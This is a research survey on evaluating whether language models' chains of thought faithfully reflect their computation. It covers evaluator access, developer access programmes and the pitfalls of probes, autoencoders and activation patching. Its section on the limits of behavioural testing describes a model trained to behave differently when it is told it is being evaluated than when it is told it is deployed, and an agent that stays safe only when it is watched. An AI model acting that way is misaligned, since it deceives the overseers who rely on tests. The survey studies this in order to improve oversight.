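| Access | What the evaluator can do | Faithfulness metrics it allows |
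|---|---|---|
| Text | Send prompts and read the replies | Hint experiments; corrupting or paraphrasing a chain of thought |
| Output probabilities | See how probable each possible next token was | CC-SHAP; tracking the answer's probability along the chain |
| Control of the forward pass | Change how the model runs on a prompt, for example by blocking attention to certain words | Attention-mask metrics |
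| Activations | Read internal values and replace them | Probes (reading only); Causal Faithfulness and NeuroFaith (replacing) |
| Gradients | Calculate how a small change to any internal value would affect the output | CRV and CIE-Scorer; fitting the lens in VERITAS |
| Weights, with permission to retrain | Change the model itself | Unlearning a reasoning step; training a model to score well on a metric |

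Even the first level of access can be incomplete. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company gave several outside testers direct access to chains of thought, which suggests that ordinary customers don't get it. If an evaluator sees only a summary of the chain, a hint missing from the summary may have been in the original.

Output probabilities allow a simple test of whether the chain of thought did any work. Let $a$ be the final answer and $C_{1:i}$ the first $i$ tokens of the chain. A method called Answer Tracing measures how much each new token raises the answer's probability:

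$$\Delta_i = p(a \mid C_{1:i}) - p(a \mid C_{1:i-1}).$$

If the chain of thought leads to the answer, the answer's probability should rise as the chain unfolds, though it can't rise much if the answer was already likely at the start. This idea is reasonable, but it was unreliable as a detector when Shen and colleagues used it as a baseline. Its accuracy was 64.3% on biomedical questions and 33.0% on LogicQA, where random guessing got 42.0%.

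A commercial fine-tuning service probably doesn't give enough access for unlearning. These services typically take training examples and return a changed model, but unlearning also requires control over which weights change and how.

Developers tend to describe outside access on a different scale. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) asked AI companies for the highest level of access that any external evaluator had before a release. The options began with the ordinary interface, then removed the safety filters, then the safety training, then offered fine-tuning without safety checks, and ended with direct read and write access to activations or weights. Only the last option would allow most of the white-box designs. Removing safeguards helps evaluators test whether a model can help someone build a weapon, but it adds little to a faithfulness metric. One company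 appears to have chosen the second option, the interface without safety filters.

### Why behaviour is not enough

The main argument for seeking deeper access is that two models can behave identically on every test and still compute differently. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that one may rely on sound reasoning and the other on a brittle shortcut. Suppose two models answer 95 to 36 + 59, and both explain that they added the digits and carried the one. If the first did this and the second used a lookup table, only the first explanation is faithful, even though the transcripts are the same.

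Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a version of this for alignment, which here means whether a model follows its intended goals outside the tests as well as in them. Let $\theta$ and $\theta'$ be two hypotheses about the model, and suppose they predict the same responses in every situation that a finite set of tests covers. Then they give every possible set of results $D$ the same probability:

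$$P_\theta(D) = P_{\theta'}(D) \quad \text{for all } D.$$

No rule for interpreting the results can distinguish the two hypotheses, and collecting more results from the same tests doesn't help. The theorem assumes that such a pair exists, so its practical importance depends on how easily one can arise.

Santos-Grueiro gives a toy example in which two agents cross a 10-by-10 grid containing lava. Visible guardrails always surround a bridge during testing, but only half the time in deployment. The first agent always avoids the lava, while the second avoids it only when there are guardrails and otherwise takes a shortcut. Over 100,000 episodes of testing, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.381%.

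A language model can learn the same kind of switch. Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to print one label when told it was being evaluated and another when told it was deployed. On new questions with the original wording of these announcements, the model printed the right label every time. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements, it printed the right label in only 15.9% of cases and neither label properly in two thirds. More varied tests might therefore have exposed this particular switch.

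For alignment, there is also a partial remedy that needs no internal access, which is to make the tests hard to recognise. Let $R$ be whether the model is in testing or deployment, and $Z$ whatever it can observe about its situation. Santos-Grueiro shows that the difference $V$ between its behaviour in the two settings has an upper limit:

$$V \leq \sqrt{2\, I(Z;R)},$$

where $I(Z;R)$ measures how much $Z$ reveals about $R$. If $Z$ reveals nothing, the model must behave the same way in both.

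This remedy doesn't help with faithfulness. The two models in the addition example could write the same text for every sum, in testing and afterwards, and one model's explanation would still be wrong about its computation. The argument for internal access is therefore stronger for faithfulness than for alignment.

But internal access doesn't guarantee an answer. Santos-Grueiro says it is an open problem to show that an internal feature corresponds to robust alignment rather than to a superficial rule that happens to work in testing. Lee and colleagues warn that changing a proposed feature often affects several behaviours at once, and may have different effects on similar inputs. Sometimes several distinct features seem to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them. An evaluator with full access could therefore still end up with two internal accounts that fit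 the measurements equally well.

### What the computing costs

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that CIE-Scorer is mainly for models whose internals the evaluator can access, such as open models. Even with an open model, circuit tracing needs transcoders for that exact model, because a transcoder learns to imitate particular feed-forward blocks. Shen and colleagues used a set that CRV's developers had released for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model that wrote the chains. An evaluator with a different model must find or train a matching set.

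Memory is a problem even for small models. Shen and colleagues used a single A100 graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, of which Llama's weights take up about 16 GB at two bytes per parameter. CRV, which traces every token, still ran out of memory on two of the four datasets, LogicQA and the biomedical questions.

CIE-Scorer fits on the same processor because it traces only selected tokens. It traced 62.4% to 68.6% fewer tokens than CRV and reduced peak memory by 48.3% to 55.2%. On the two datasets where CRV finished, running time fell by 67.6% for TruthfulQA and 46.7% for AQuA, a set of algebra problems. Shen and colleagues also report memory savings for the two datasets where CRV ran out of memory, but they don't explain how they measured CRV's peak there, so those two figures deserve less weight.

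Tracing fewer tokens can also change the result. When Shen and colleagues selected tokens only by how uncertain the model was about them, accuracy on LogicQA fell from 69.0% to 58.0%. Their full selection method does better, but it also takes computing time because the model has to rewrite part of the sentence for each candidate token.

The shortened trace could be a bigger problem for a hint experiment. It includes only features at the selected tokens, which are all in the sentence being examined, so features at the hint's position in the prompt would be missing from the graph. The hint's influence might still show up in features at later tokens, but those features would be harder to connect to the hint. An evaluator who suspects a particular hint should add its tokens to the trace and allow for the extra memory.

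The patching and unlearning designs don't need transcoders, but they need many runs. Causal Faithfulness restores one activation at a time, so a model with 40 layers would need 800 runs for a question with 20 tokens from the edit onwards. Unlearning needs a separate short training run for every sentence of every chain.

### What developers allow in 2026

With a closed model, the evaluator needs the developer's permission. In November 2025, OpenAI by default gave outside testers models that were ready for the public. It offered deeper access when an evaluation required it, such as to versions trained to answer any request, even a harmful one. Testers signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI had to approve what they published.

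Developers promised more access in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Both companies also signed a White House accord committing them to independent external assessment. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that this oversight is voluntary and that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see.

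In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Six METR employees have company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

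Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. The restriction on architecture could hinder a white-box metric, because the metric's data can reveal part of the architecture. The length of a residual-stream vector is the stream's width, and a grid of patching effects has one row per layer. METR could perhaps run a patching metric through Anthropic's tools and see only the final score, but it would then struggle to check whether the tools had patched the right activations.

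OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their access can include model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. The terms for individual assessors are narrower. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to sample from checkpoints of its largest reinforcement learning run. Sampling provides text, which is enough for a hint experiment but not for patching.

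Two of the assessments come closer to measuring faithfulness. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months at OpenAI. The team will study, among other questions, whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to subvert its developers' control. Goodfire has the clearest white-box role, since its interpretability researchers will analyse model internals. It plans to publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

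Critics say this falls well short of employee-like access. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told reporters that the assessors have very narrow scopes and can't read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio also reports OpenAI's response that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time.

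Access to colleagues and messages matters more for a general safety audit than for a faithfulness metric, but the grounds for withholding information matter for both. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. A request to patch activations could raise all three concerns.

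Regulators may eventually have more power to obtain access. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request access to a general-purpose model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models commit to using independent external evaluators for the riskiest ones, with some exceptions. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's work with government testing institutes in the United States and Britain, which is also voluntary.

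### Why developers refuse, and the case for more access

Developers have good reasons to be careful about granting access. A model's weights are stored in files, and The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI* quotes OpenAI's concern that someone could steal them. Outside evaluators are also targets. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached no sensitive information. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Working with outsiders also takes staff time.

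But the risk of theft is mainly a reason not to hand over the weights, and most white-box metrics don't require handing them over. To run a patching experiment, an evaluator needs to be able to replace an activation and read a probability. The developer could allow this on its own premises or through a secure interface that never releases the weights. Trade secrets are harder to deal with. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can also be relevant to a model's risks.

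In their 2024 paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues argued for wider access because auditors who can use weights, activations and gradients can attack a model more effectively and interpret it more thoroughly than auditors who can only send it prompts. They also argued that technical, physical and legal safeguards could keep the security risks small. The on-site teams of 2026 already work under such safeguards, so extending their access to activations would be a smaller change than it was in 2024.

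### Using an open model as a stand-in

An evaluator who can't access a closed model's internals may run the metric on an open model instead. The score then describes the open model, and applying it to the closed one requires a further argument. Acknowledgement rates varied widely among Young's 12 open models, which shows that models differ too much to assume the score carries over. The choice of open model could therefore determine the conclusion.

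An open model could write exactly the same text as the closed model but produce it in a different way, so similar behavior doesn't by itself make it a reliable stand-in. Comparing the two models on the same hinted questions is still useful, because a mismatch can rule a stand-in out. If the closed model follows a hint that the open model ignores, patching the open model can't explain why the hint worked.

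Wang and colleagues fed the closed model's finished text to an open model. This is a weaker substitute than repeating the whole experiment on the open model, where the activations at least come from the model that chose the answer and wrote the explanation.

Stand-ins are more useful for developing a metric and for suggesting what to test on the closed model. Suppose patching shows that an open model relies on a hint only when the hint comes from an authority. The evaluator can then vary the hint's source in prompts to the closed model and see whether its answers follow the same pattern. The result would be evidence about the closed model's behaviour, but not about how it computes its answers.

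### Letting the developer run the test

The developer can also run the metric itself and report the score. The measurement then comes from the right model, but readers have to trust the developer's choice of questions, layers and controls. They also need to know how many versions of the metric the developer tried, because publishing only the most flattering of ten results can mislead readers even if every number is accurate.

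Outside reviewers can catch some of these problems. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it tested how dangerous the model could become if a malicious user retrained it. The company asked outside assessors to review the methods and results instead of repeating the work, because few organisations outside the major labs have the necessary infrastructure. Over several weeks, OpenAI changed the procedure in response to their feedback and recorded why it rejected some of their recommendations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar arrangement, a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.

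Reviewers have a harder time checking numbers when the evidence behind them isn't public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. But the risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal evaluation suites, that readers can't check. METR tried to mark where its conclusions drew on such evidence.

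An evaluator who has to rely on the developer can reduce these problems by specifying the layers and the control in advance, supplying the code, and keeping the test questions secret until the run. They should also ask for the effects of the real intervention, $\Delta(I_C)$, and its control, $\Delta(I_0)$, as well as the difference between them. A difference of two percentage points is more convincing if the control moved the answer by one point than if it moved it by forty.

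The evaluator and the developer should agree before the run on what the evaluator can publish. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redaction affects what it found. For a patching metric, the layer-by-layer results are an obvious candidate for redaction because they reveal the number of layers. The control's result can usually be reported as a single number that reveals nothing about the architecture, so there is little reason to redact it.

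## Testing whether the interpretability assumptions hold

An evaluator with full access can measure almost anything inside a model, but must still interpret the measurements. White-box metrics rely on four assumptions, and published experiments contain counterexamples to each: the model uses the information that a probe can decode, a readable feature or description matches what the model computes, an intervention works through the mechanism the evaluator thinks it does, and no other explanation of the model's internals fits the measurements equally well.

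### Three levels of causal claim

Many of these failures come from using evidence for one kind of claim to support a stronger kind. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about a model's internals using a ranking from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An *association* claim is that two things go together. An *intervention* claim is that changing one thing changes another. A *counterfactual* claim is that, for a particular input, changing one thing would have changed the other. Evidence for an association doesn't establish an intervention claim, and evidence from interventions doesn't by itself establish a counterfactual one.

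| Level | Evidence from a hint experiment | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A probe on the explanation's first token predicts which letter the hint named. | The letter is decodable at that position. | Whether the explanation uses the letter |
| Intervention | Replacing that activation changes the explanations, averaged over many questions. | This edit changes explanations on the tested questions. | Whether this is the main route, and whether the effect holds for new prompts |
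| Counterfactual | On one question, an edit that removes only the hint's influence changes the explanation. | The hint shaped this explanation. | Whether it shaped any others |

Whether a particular explanation is faithful is usually a counterfactual question about a single answer. For example, "I chose B because metals conduct electricity" is a claim about one answer. If patching an activation changes 30% of explanations, the evaluator knows that explanations are sometimes sensitive to that activation, but not whether this particular explanation was.

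Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. An evaluator can test some counterfactuals in a language model by switching off random sampling and rerunning the same prompt with one activation changed, which shows what that edit does to that run. But finding out what the model would have written if it had ignored the professor requires an edit that removes the professor's influence and nothing else.

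### Does the model use what a probe can decode?

A probe's accuracy is evidence of an association, but people often cite it as evidence that the model uses the decoded information. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested both claims on the same models. The models solved competition maths problems with a chain of thought, and a probe trained on 100 problems predicted from a hidden state whether the final answer would be wrong. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong chain gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. On 200 new problems, the probe reached 0.953 for the small model Qwen2.5-3B when it read the hidden state at the last token of the finished chain. The model's stated confidence was much less informative, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong chains and 4.87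 for correct ones.

Yuan and colleagues say that the first reasoning step comes before any error appears in the text. At that step, the probe's AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a classifier that used only the step's words. They take this gap as evidence that the model detects errors that it does not show in its text.

That reading is hard to accept as it stands, because the text classifier uses only word frequencies and could miss a wrong equation that a competent reader would spot. The hidden state also carries information about the question, which the text classifier was not given, so the probe may partly be detecting hard problems. Yuan and colleagues control for difficulty by sampling five chains for each of 50 problems and comparing wrong and correct chains for the same problem. With Qwen2.5-3B, the wrong chains scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the correct ones. If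 the scores are normally distributed, this corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.65.

The probe also had difficulty picking out correct chains. When it was used to choose the best of 12 chains for each problem, it chose a correct one 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random pick and 75% for a majority vote. At least one of the 12 chains was correct for 88% of the problems, so a probe that could reliably tell right chains from wrong ones would have come much closer to 88%.

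To test whether the model uses the signal, Yuan and colleagues took problems that it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. They copied hidden states from a correct chain into a new run, either completely or as a blend,

$$h' = (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{wrong}} + \alpha\,h_{\text{correct}},$$

and separately tried subtracting the probe's error direction. The table gives the share of correct answers.

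| Change to the hidden state | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Replace with the correct chain's state | 35% | 33% |
| Blend, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 52% | 20% |
| Blend, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0% | 7% |
| Subtract the error direction, strength 0.5 | 65% | 47% |
| Subtract the error direction, strength 2 | 61% | 47% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic but not causal, but their experiments leave open whether the model uses it. The blending results are weak evidence. An equal blend took the 3B model to 0% while complete replacement left it at 35%, so the mixture probably broke the model, and we can learn little from a broken model about what the intact one uses. Subtracting the error direction is a gentler test, and it raised the 7B model from 33% to 47%. However, all the percentages for that model fit a sample of 15 problems, in which case the gain would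 be only two problems.

Sudheendra and Srivastava's 2026 study of logical validity has a more informative comparison. According to Eftekharizadeh, their probes distinguished valid from invalid arguments almost perfectly, even where the models' own judgements were near chance. Interventions along the probe's direction had weak effects, and comparisons with random directions provided no evidence that these effects were specific to validity.

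*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a similar result for mistakes in chains of thought. A probe direction separated cases where a model carried a mistake through to its answer from cases where it didn't, but steering along this direction changed the error rate no more than steering along a random one. An apparent increase in the error rate under steering, from 5.3% to as much as 30.3% in an early summary, was an artifact of pooling three groups of questions. Their error rates were about 0%, 0% and 94%, an average of about 31%, whatever the direction or strength of the steering.

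A probe can be accurate without detecting the property it was trained to detect. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning in Qwen3-14B, using one benchmark for each type. The probes were 100% accurate at layer 32. But each benchmark had its own format, and accuracy fell to chance once Sahoo and colleagues removed the differences due to format.

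When steering fails, the probe may have found the wrong direction, so none of this proves that models ignore decodable information. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) investigates this possibility using people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, because earlier research had found a direction that changes the year the model gives. So if a probe reads birth years accurately but steering along its direction fails, the probe is at fault. According to the paper, fitting probes without regularisation, a penalty on large weights, tends to favour directions that allow accurate reading but not steering.

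There is also decent evidence that models use what a probe decodes. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave eight models causal questions whose prompts contradict common sense, for example by stating that smoking prevents lung cancer. A probe trained only on commonsense questions recovered the answer that the prompt supported at least 96.9% of the time in every model, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right 35% to 53% of the time. Ding and Zhang then erased a related direction from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B and measured how much the model's output probabilities differed between paired questions with cause and effect swapped. Erasing the direction shrank this difference by 96.3%, whereas erasing a random direction left it almost unchanged.

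Moving the activation along the same direction didn't reliably change any answers. Copying in the whole hidden state from a matching commonsense question corrected 57% of the 42 answers that the model had got wrong. But Ding and Zhang intervened at layer 27 of a 28-layer model, where the hidden state is close to the output, so they may just have copied the other question's answer. The erasure result is more convincing evidence of use, although it comes from ordinary commonsense questions and not from the ones that the model got wrong.

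An evaluator should start by finding out what the probe reads, and only then test whether the model uses it. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, explains why accuracy can't settle what a probe reads. Let $T$ be the property of interest and $N$ a nuisance, each either 0 or 1, and compare the scores

$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \tfrac{1}{2}N.$$

Both scores rank every case with $T=1$ above every case with $T=0$, so both have an AUROC of 1. But $s_2$ also changes when only the nuisance changes.

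Real probes can behave like $s_2$. In one of Klein's tests, probes were trained to judge from restaurant reviews whether the service was good, using data in which service and food ratings agreed 90% of the time. For the Qwen2.5-7B probes statistically tied for the best accuracy, rewriting only a review's comments on the food moved the service scores by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. Training on data in which service and food were uncorrelated reduced the shift to between 2% and 28% for the most accurate probes. When an evaluator can't get such data, Klein suggests choosing the probe that does best on cases where the property and the nuisance disagree. In the restaurant test, this helped less than uncorrelated training data did, lowering the average shift from 69% to 54%.

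In hint experiments, a probe that is supposed to read the hint's letter could just be reading the model's answer, because the two are the same on every question the experiments keep. The evaluator should add questions on which the model answered differently from the hint, and check that the probe still reads the hint's letter. If it does, the evaluator can erase or swap the probe's direction and compare the effect on the explanation with that of a matched control.

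### Does the readout describe the model?

An evaluator who compares an explanation with dictionary labels or verbal readouts assumes that those labels or readouts describe the model's computation. Heap and colleagues tested this assumption in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025). They trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing, and scored the features automatically. A language model read passages on which a feature was active and wrote a label for it, and the score measured how well the label predicted the feature's activity on other passages. In many settings, features from random transformers scored about as well as features from trained ones.

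Even layers with random weights pass on information about the words in the prompt, so a feature that responds to the word "professor" will get an accurate label in a network that has never learned to do anything with that word. A high score for the label therefore shows that it fits the feature's activity, but not that the feature plays any part in a computation the model learned.

A later version of Heap and colleagues' paper recommends routine comparisons with random models and measures of how abstract the features are, rather than abandoning dictionaries. Features can also pass tests that no random model could. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the answer, "Austin". When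 the researchers suppressed it and put in a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If a feature had been mislabelled, the change they predicted probably wouldn't have happened.

The features in this test belong to a transcoder, which could match the model's outputs by different means. Šekrst and Geld point out that the test reduces this problem without removing it. The researchers read the answer from the original model, but the parts they changed still belonged to the transcoder.

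Dictionary labels also don't reliably identify the directions that control behaviour. Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* used a sparse autoencoder to decompose vectors that steer a small Gemma model towards 950 concepts. If the vectors and the dictionary represented concepts in the same way, the decomposition should have picked out the matching features. But the matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which wasn't significantly better than chance. The mismatch could come from the steering vectors, the dictionary or its labels. Whatever the cause, an evaluator can't assume that a feature labelled "appeal to authority" is what makes a model defer to a professor.

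Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, describe a whole activation in English instead of labelling separate features. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns an activation $h$ into a short description. Another copy, the reconstructor, uses only the description to produce an activation $\hat{h}$. Training rewards the pair for making $\hat{h}$ close to $h$, and researchers judge the result by the fraction of variance explained,

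$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. For three Claude models, the figure was about 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can identify an activation without correctly explaining what the activation does. In a hint experiment, for example, the description "the model is relying on the professor's answer, B" could score well even if the model isn't relying on that answer, because "professor" and "B" are enough to reconstruct an activation that encodes those words.

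The training method doesn't close this gap. The verbaliser first learns from summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation, and a penalty then keeps its descriptions close to that style. This makes the descriptions fluent, but the developers acknowledge that the reconstruction objective doesn't require a description to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. Starting from summaries may make the problem harder to notice, since a plausible summary of the prompt can look like an account of what the model is doing with it.

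The developers also had evidence for the method besides reconstruction. When Claude was writing a rhyming couplet, the description at the line break included a plan to end on "rabbit". The developers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. Claude then ended the line on "mouse" about half the time. In another case, the description indicated that the model was repeating an earlier answer instead of using a tool's output, and circuit tracing supported this.

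These interventions show that the described state affects the output, which is a stronger result than good reconstruction, but they often can't confirm the exact wording of the description. One set of descriptions indicated that a model believed it was being tested, and the measure changed as expected when the researchers made prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial-looking prompts would have changed in the same way.

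For a dictionary, the evaluator should train a second one on a randomly weighted copy of the model and check whether the faithfulness metric gives a different result. A metric that gives much the same score for both is not measuring anything the model learned. For a verbal description, the evaluator should edit the claim that matters, steer with the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions, and look for the predicted change in the original model's output. The test should also include prompts on which the claim and its closest alternative make different predictions, such as an artificial-looking prompt that plainly isn't a test.

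### Does the intervention work by the credited route?

An intervention can change the output exactly as predicted and still mislead the evaluator about how the model normally works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described such a case in their 2023 paper *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* When researchers patch only one direction within an activation, the patch may work by activating a pathway that is normally dormant.

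A two-dimensional example shows how. Let $s = 1$ when the hint names B and $s = -1$ when it names C, and suppose that one component of the model has the activation $h = (s, 0)$. The first number records the hint, but nothing later in the model reads it. Later layers do read the second number, but it is always zero. The model's preference for B over C is

$$z = r + 2h_2,$$

where $r$ is the contribution of some other component that really carries the hint. On a prompt with a hint for B, $r = 1$, so $z = 1$ and the model answers B.

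Now suppose the evaluator patches only the direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, using a run with a hint for C. The new activation is

$$h' = h^B + \big[(h^C - h^B)\cdot v\big]\,v = (1,0) - (1,1) = (0,-1).$$

The second number has changed from 0 to −1, so $z$ falls to −1 and the model answers C. Copying the whole activation from the other run instead gives $(-1, 0)$, which leaves $z$ at 1 and the answer at B. The component has no influence on the answer in normal use, although the patch makes it look as if the evaluator has found where the model stores the hint. The patch changed the answer because $v$ mixes the first number, which varies with the hint but doesn't affect the answer, with the second, which affects the answer but never varies in normal use.

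An automatic search makes this more likely, because methods such as distributed alignment search look for the direction whose patch best produces the desired change in the output. In this example, $v$ moves the output further towards C than any other direction the evaluator could patch. Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in real language models, both in recalling facts and in identifying who receives something in a sentence. They also reported a case in which patching a direction did find the right place, so they didn't reject the method altogether.

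Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most researchers would accept. For example, suppose the activation is $h = (s, -s)$ and the model's preference is $z = r + h_1 + h_2$, so that the first unit pushes towards the hinted letter and the second pushes back equally hard. Patching the first unit alone changes the answer to C, while copying the whole activation changes nothing. These results are the same as before, and so is the geometry, apart from a rotation and a change of scale. Yet "the first unit carries the hint, and the second cancels it" is a good description of this component.

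Wu and colleagues also attributed the illusions found in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their search. This objection could be right even if the definition were fine. Either way, an evaluator still needs to know whether a particular search has found a direction that the model relies on.

The disagreement matters less for faithfulness than for interpretability in general. In both examples the component as a whole contributes nothing to the answer, so the evaluator shouldn't conclude that it passes on the hint. The examples differ in whether a more detailed account would include two cancelling units or one unused number. An evaluator who only wants to know whether the hint reaches the explanation through this component doesn't need to settle that question.

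An evaluator can test whether the model normally uses the chosen direction by patching the whole component as well as the direction. If only the direction has an effect, the evaluator can claim only that it can change the output. An evaluator with access to the weights can also split the direction into a part that later layers read and a part that they don't, and patch only the part they read. In the first example, this part is $(0,1)$, and patching it has no effect because the second number is zero in both runs.

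Causal Faithfulness avoids this illusion because it restores complete activations. NeuroFaith's classification version is more exposed because it subtracts a concept vector at increasing strength, which can produce activations that never occur on real prompts. Evaluators using it should check that the resulting activations stay within the range that ordinary texts produce.

### Does another explanation fit equally well?

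Even a correct intervention result can fit several accounts of the computation. For example, a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 could check for "at least one, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both procedures give the right output for every input.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues asked whether standard interpretability methods can tell such procedures apart. They trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They examined two common strategies. The first is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what it does. The second is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for activations that act like its variables.

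Neither strategy produced a unique explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm could match different sets of activations. A large language model might have fewer competing explanations than a tiny network, but nobody can check all the candidates in a model that large, so finding one that fits is weaker evidence than it seems.

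There may also be many candidates because the method is too flexible. The second strategy usually relies on *causal abstraction*, under which a network implements an algorithm if some map links the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. Researchers test a map by swapping activations between two runs and checking whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would if they swapped the matching variables. Most studies use linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can match any algorithm if the maps can be arbitrarily complex.

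A sufficiently complex map can pass swap tests even when the network doesn't run the algorithm being tested. This is roughly because a hidden state often keeps enough information to identify the whole input. The map can recover the input, run the algorithm itself, and choose an activation that makes the network produce the required output. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the map performed. Sutter and colleagues showed this with randomly initialised language models on a task of completing sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". These models couldn't do the task, but the maps still passed 100% of the swap tests.

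Evaluators usually require the map to be linear. This keeps the map from doing most of the computation itself, but it assumes that models store the relevant information linearly. If they don't, a real mechanism will fail the test. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex the map may be. An evaluator can at least fit the same kind of map to a copy of the model with random weights, and to an algorithm that the model almost certainly doesn't use. If either fits about as well as the proposed explanation, the fit is not evidence for that explanation.

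Better data can also rule out competing explanations. Joshi and colleagues say that evidence identifies a set of explanations that the tests so far can't tell apart. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can separate the two inside the model. Suppose every hint comes from a professor and appears in the last sentence of the prompt. A circuit that responds to these hints might represent deference to experts, or it might just copy the last letter mentioned. The evaluator can move the hint to the start of the prompt, or attribute it to a small child, and see which explanation predicts the change in the circuit and in the answer.

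It makes sense to list the main rival accounts of the model's behaviour before running the experiment, because afterwards it's tempting to stop at the first one that fits. But the evaluator doesn't always have to find the one correct account. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an account may be good enough if it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it. For a faithfulness test, it may be enough that the surviving accounts agree on the point in dispute. Whether the model defers to the professor or copies the last letter, the hint changed the answer, and an explanation that cites only the conductivity of metals omits the hint's influence.

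## Building a matched control

Almost any edit to a model's activations changes its output a little, and a flexible probe can find a pattern in almost anything. An effect therefore means little until the evaluator uses a matched control to estimate how large it would have been without the variable in question.

Suppose an evaluator claims that an attention head carries the hinted letter to the explanation. They test this by copying the head's output from a run with a hint for C into a run with a hint for B, and the explanation shifts towards C. The claim has to name the variable, here the letter, because a vaguer claim, such as that the head matters for the explanation, would also be true of a head the model needs for grammar.

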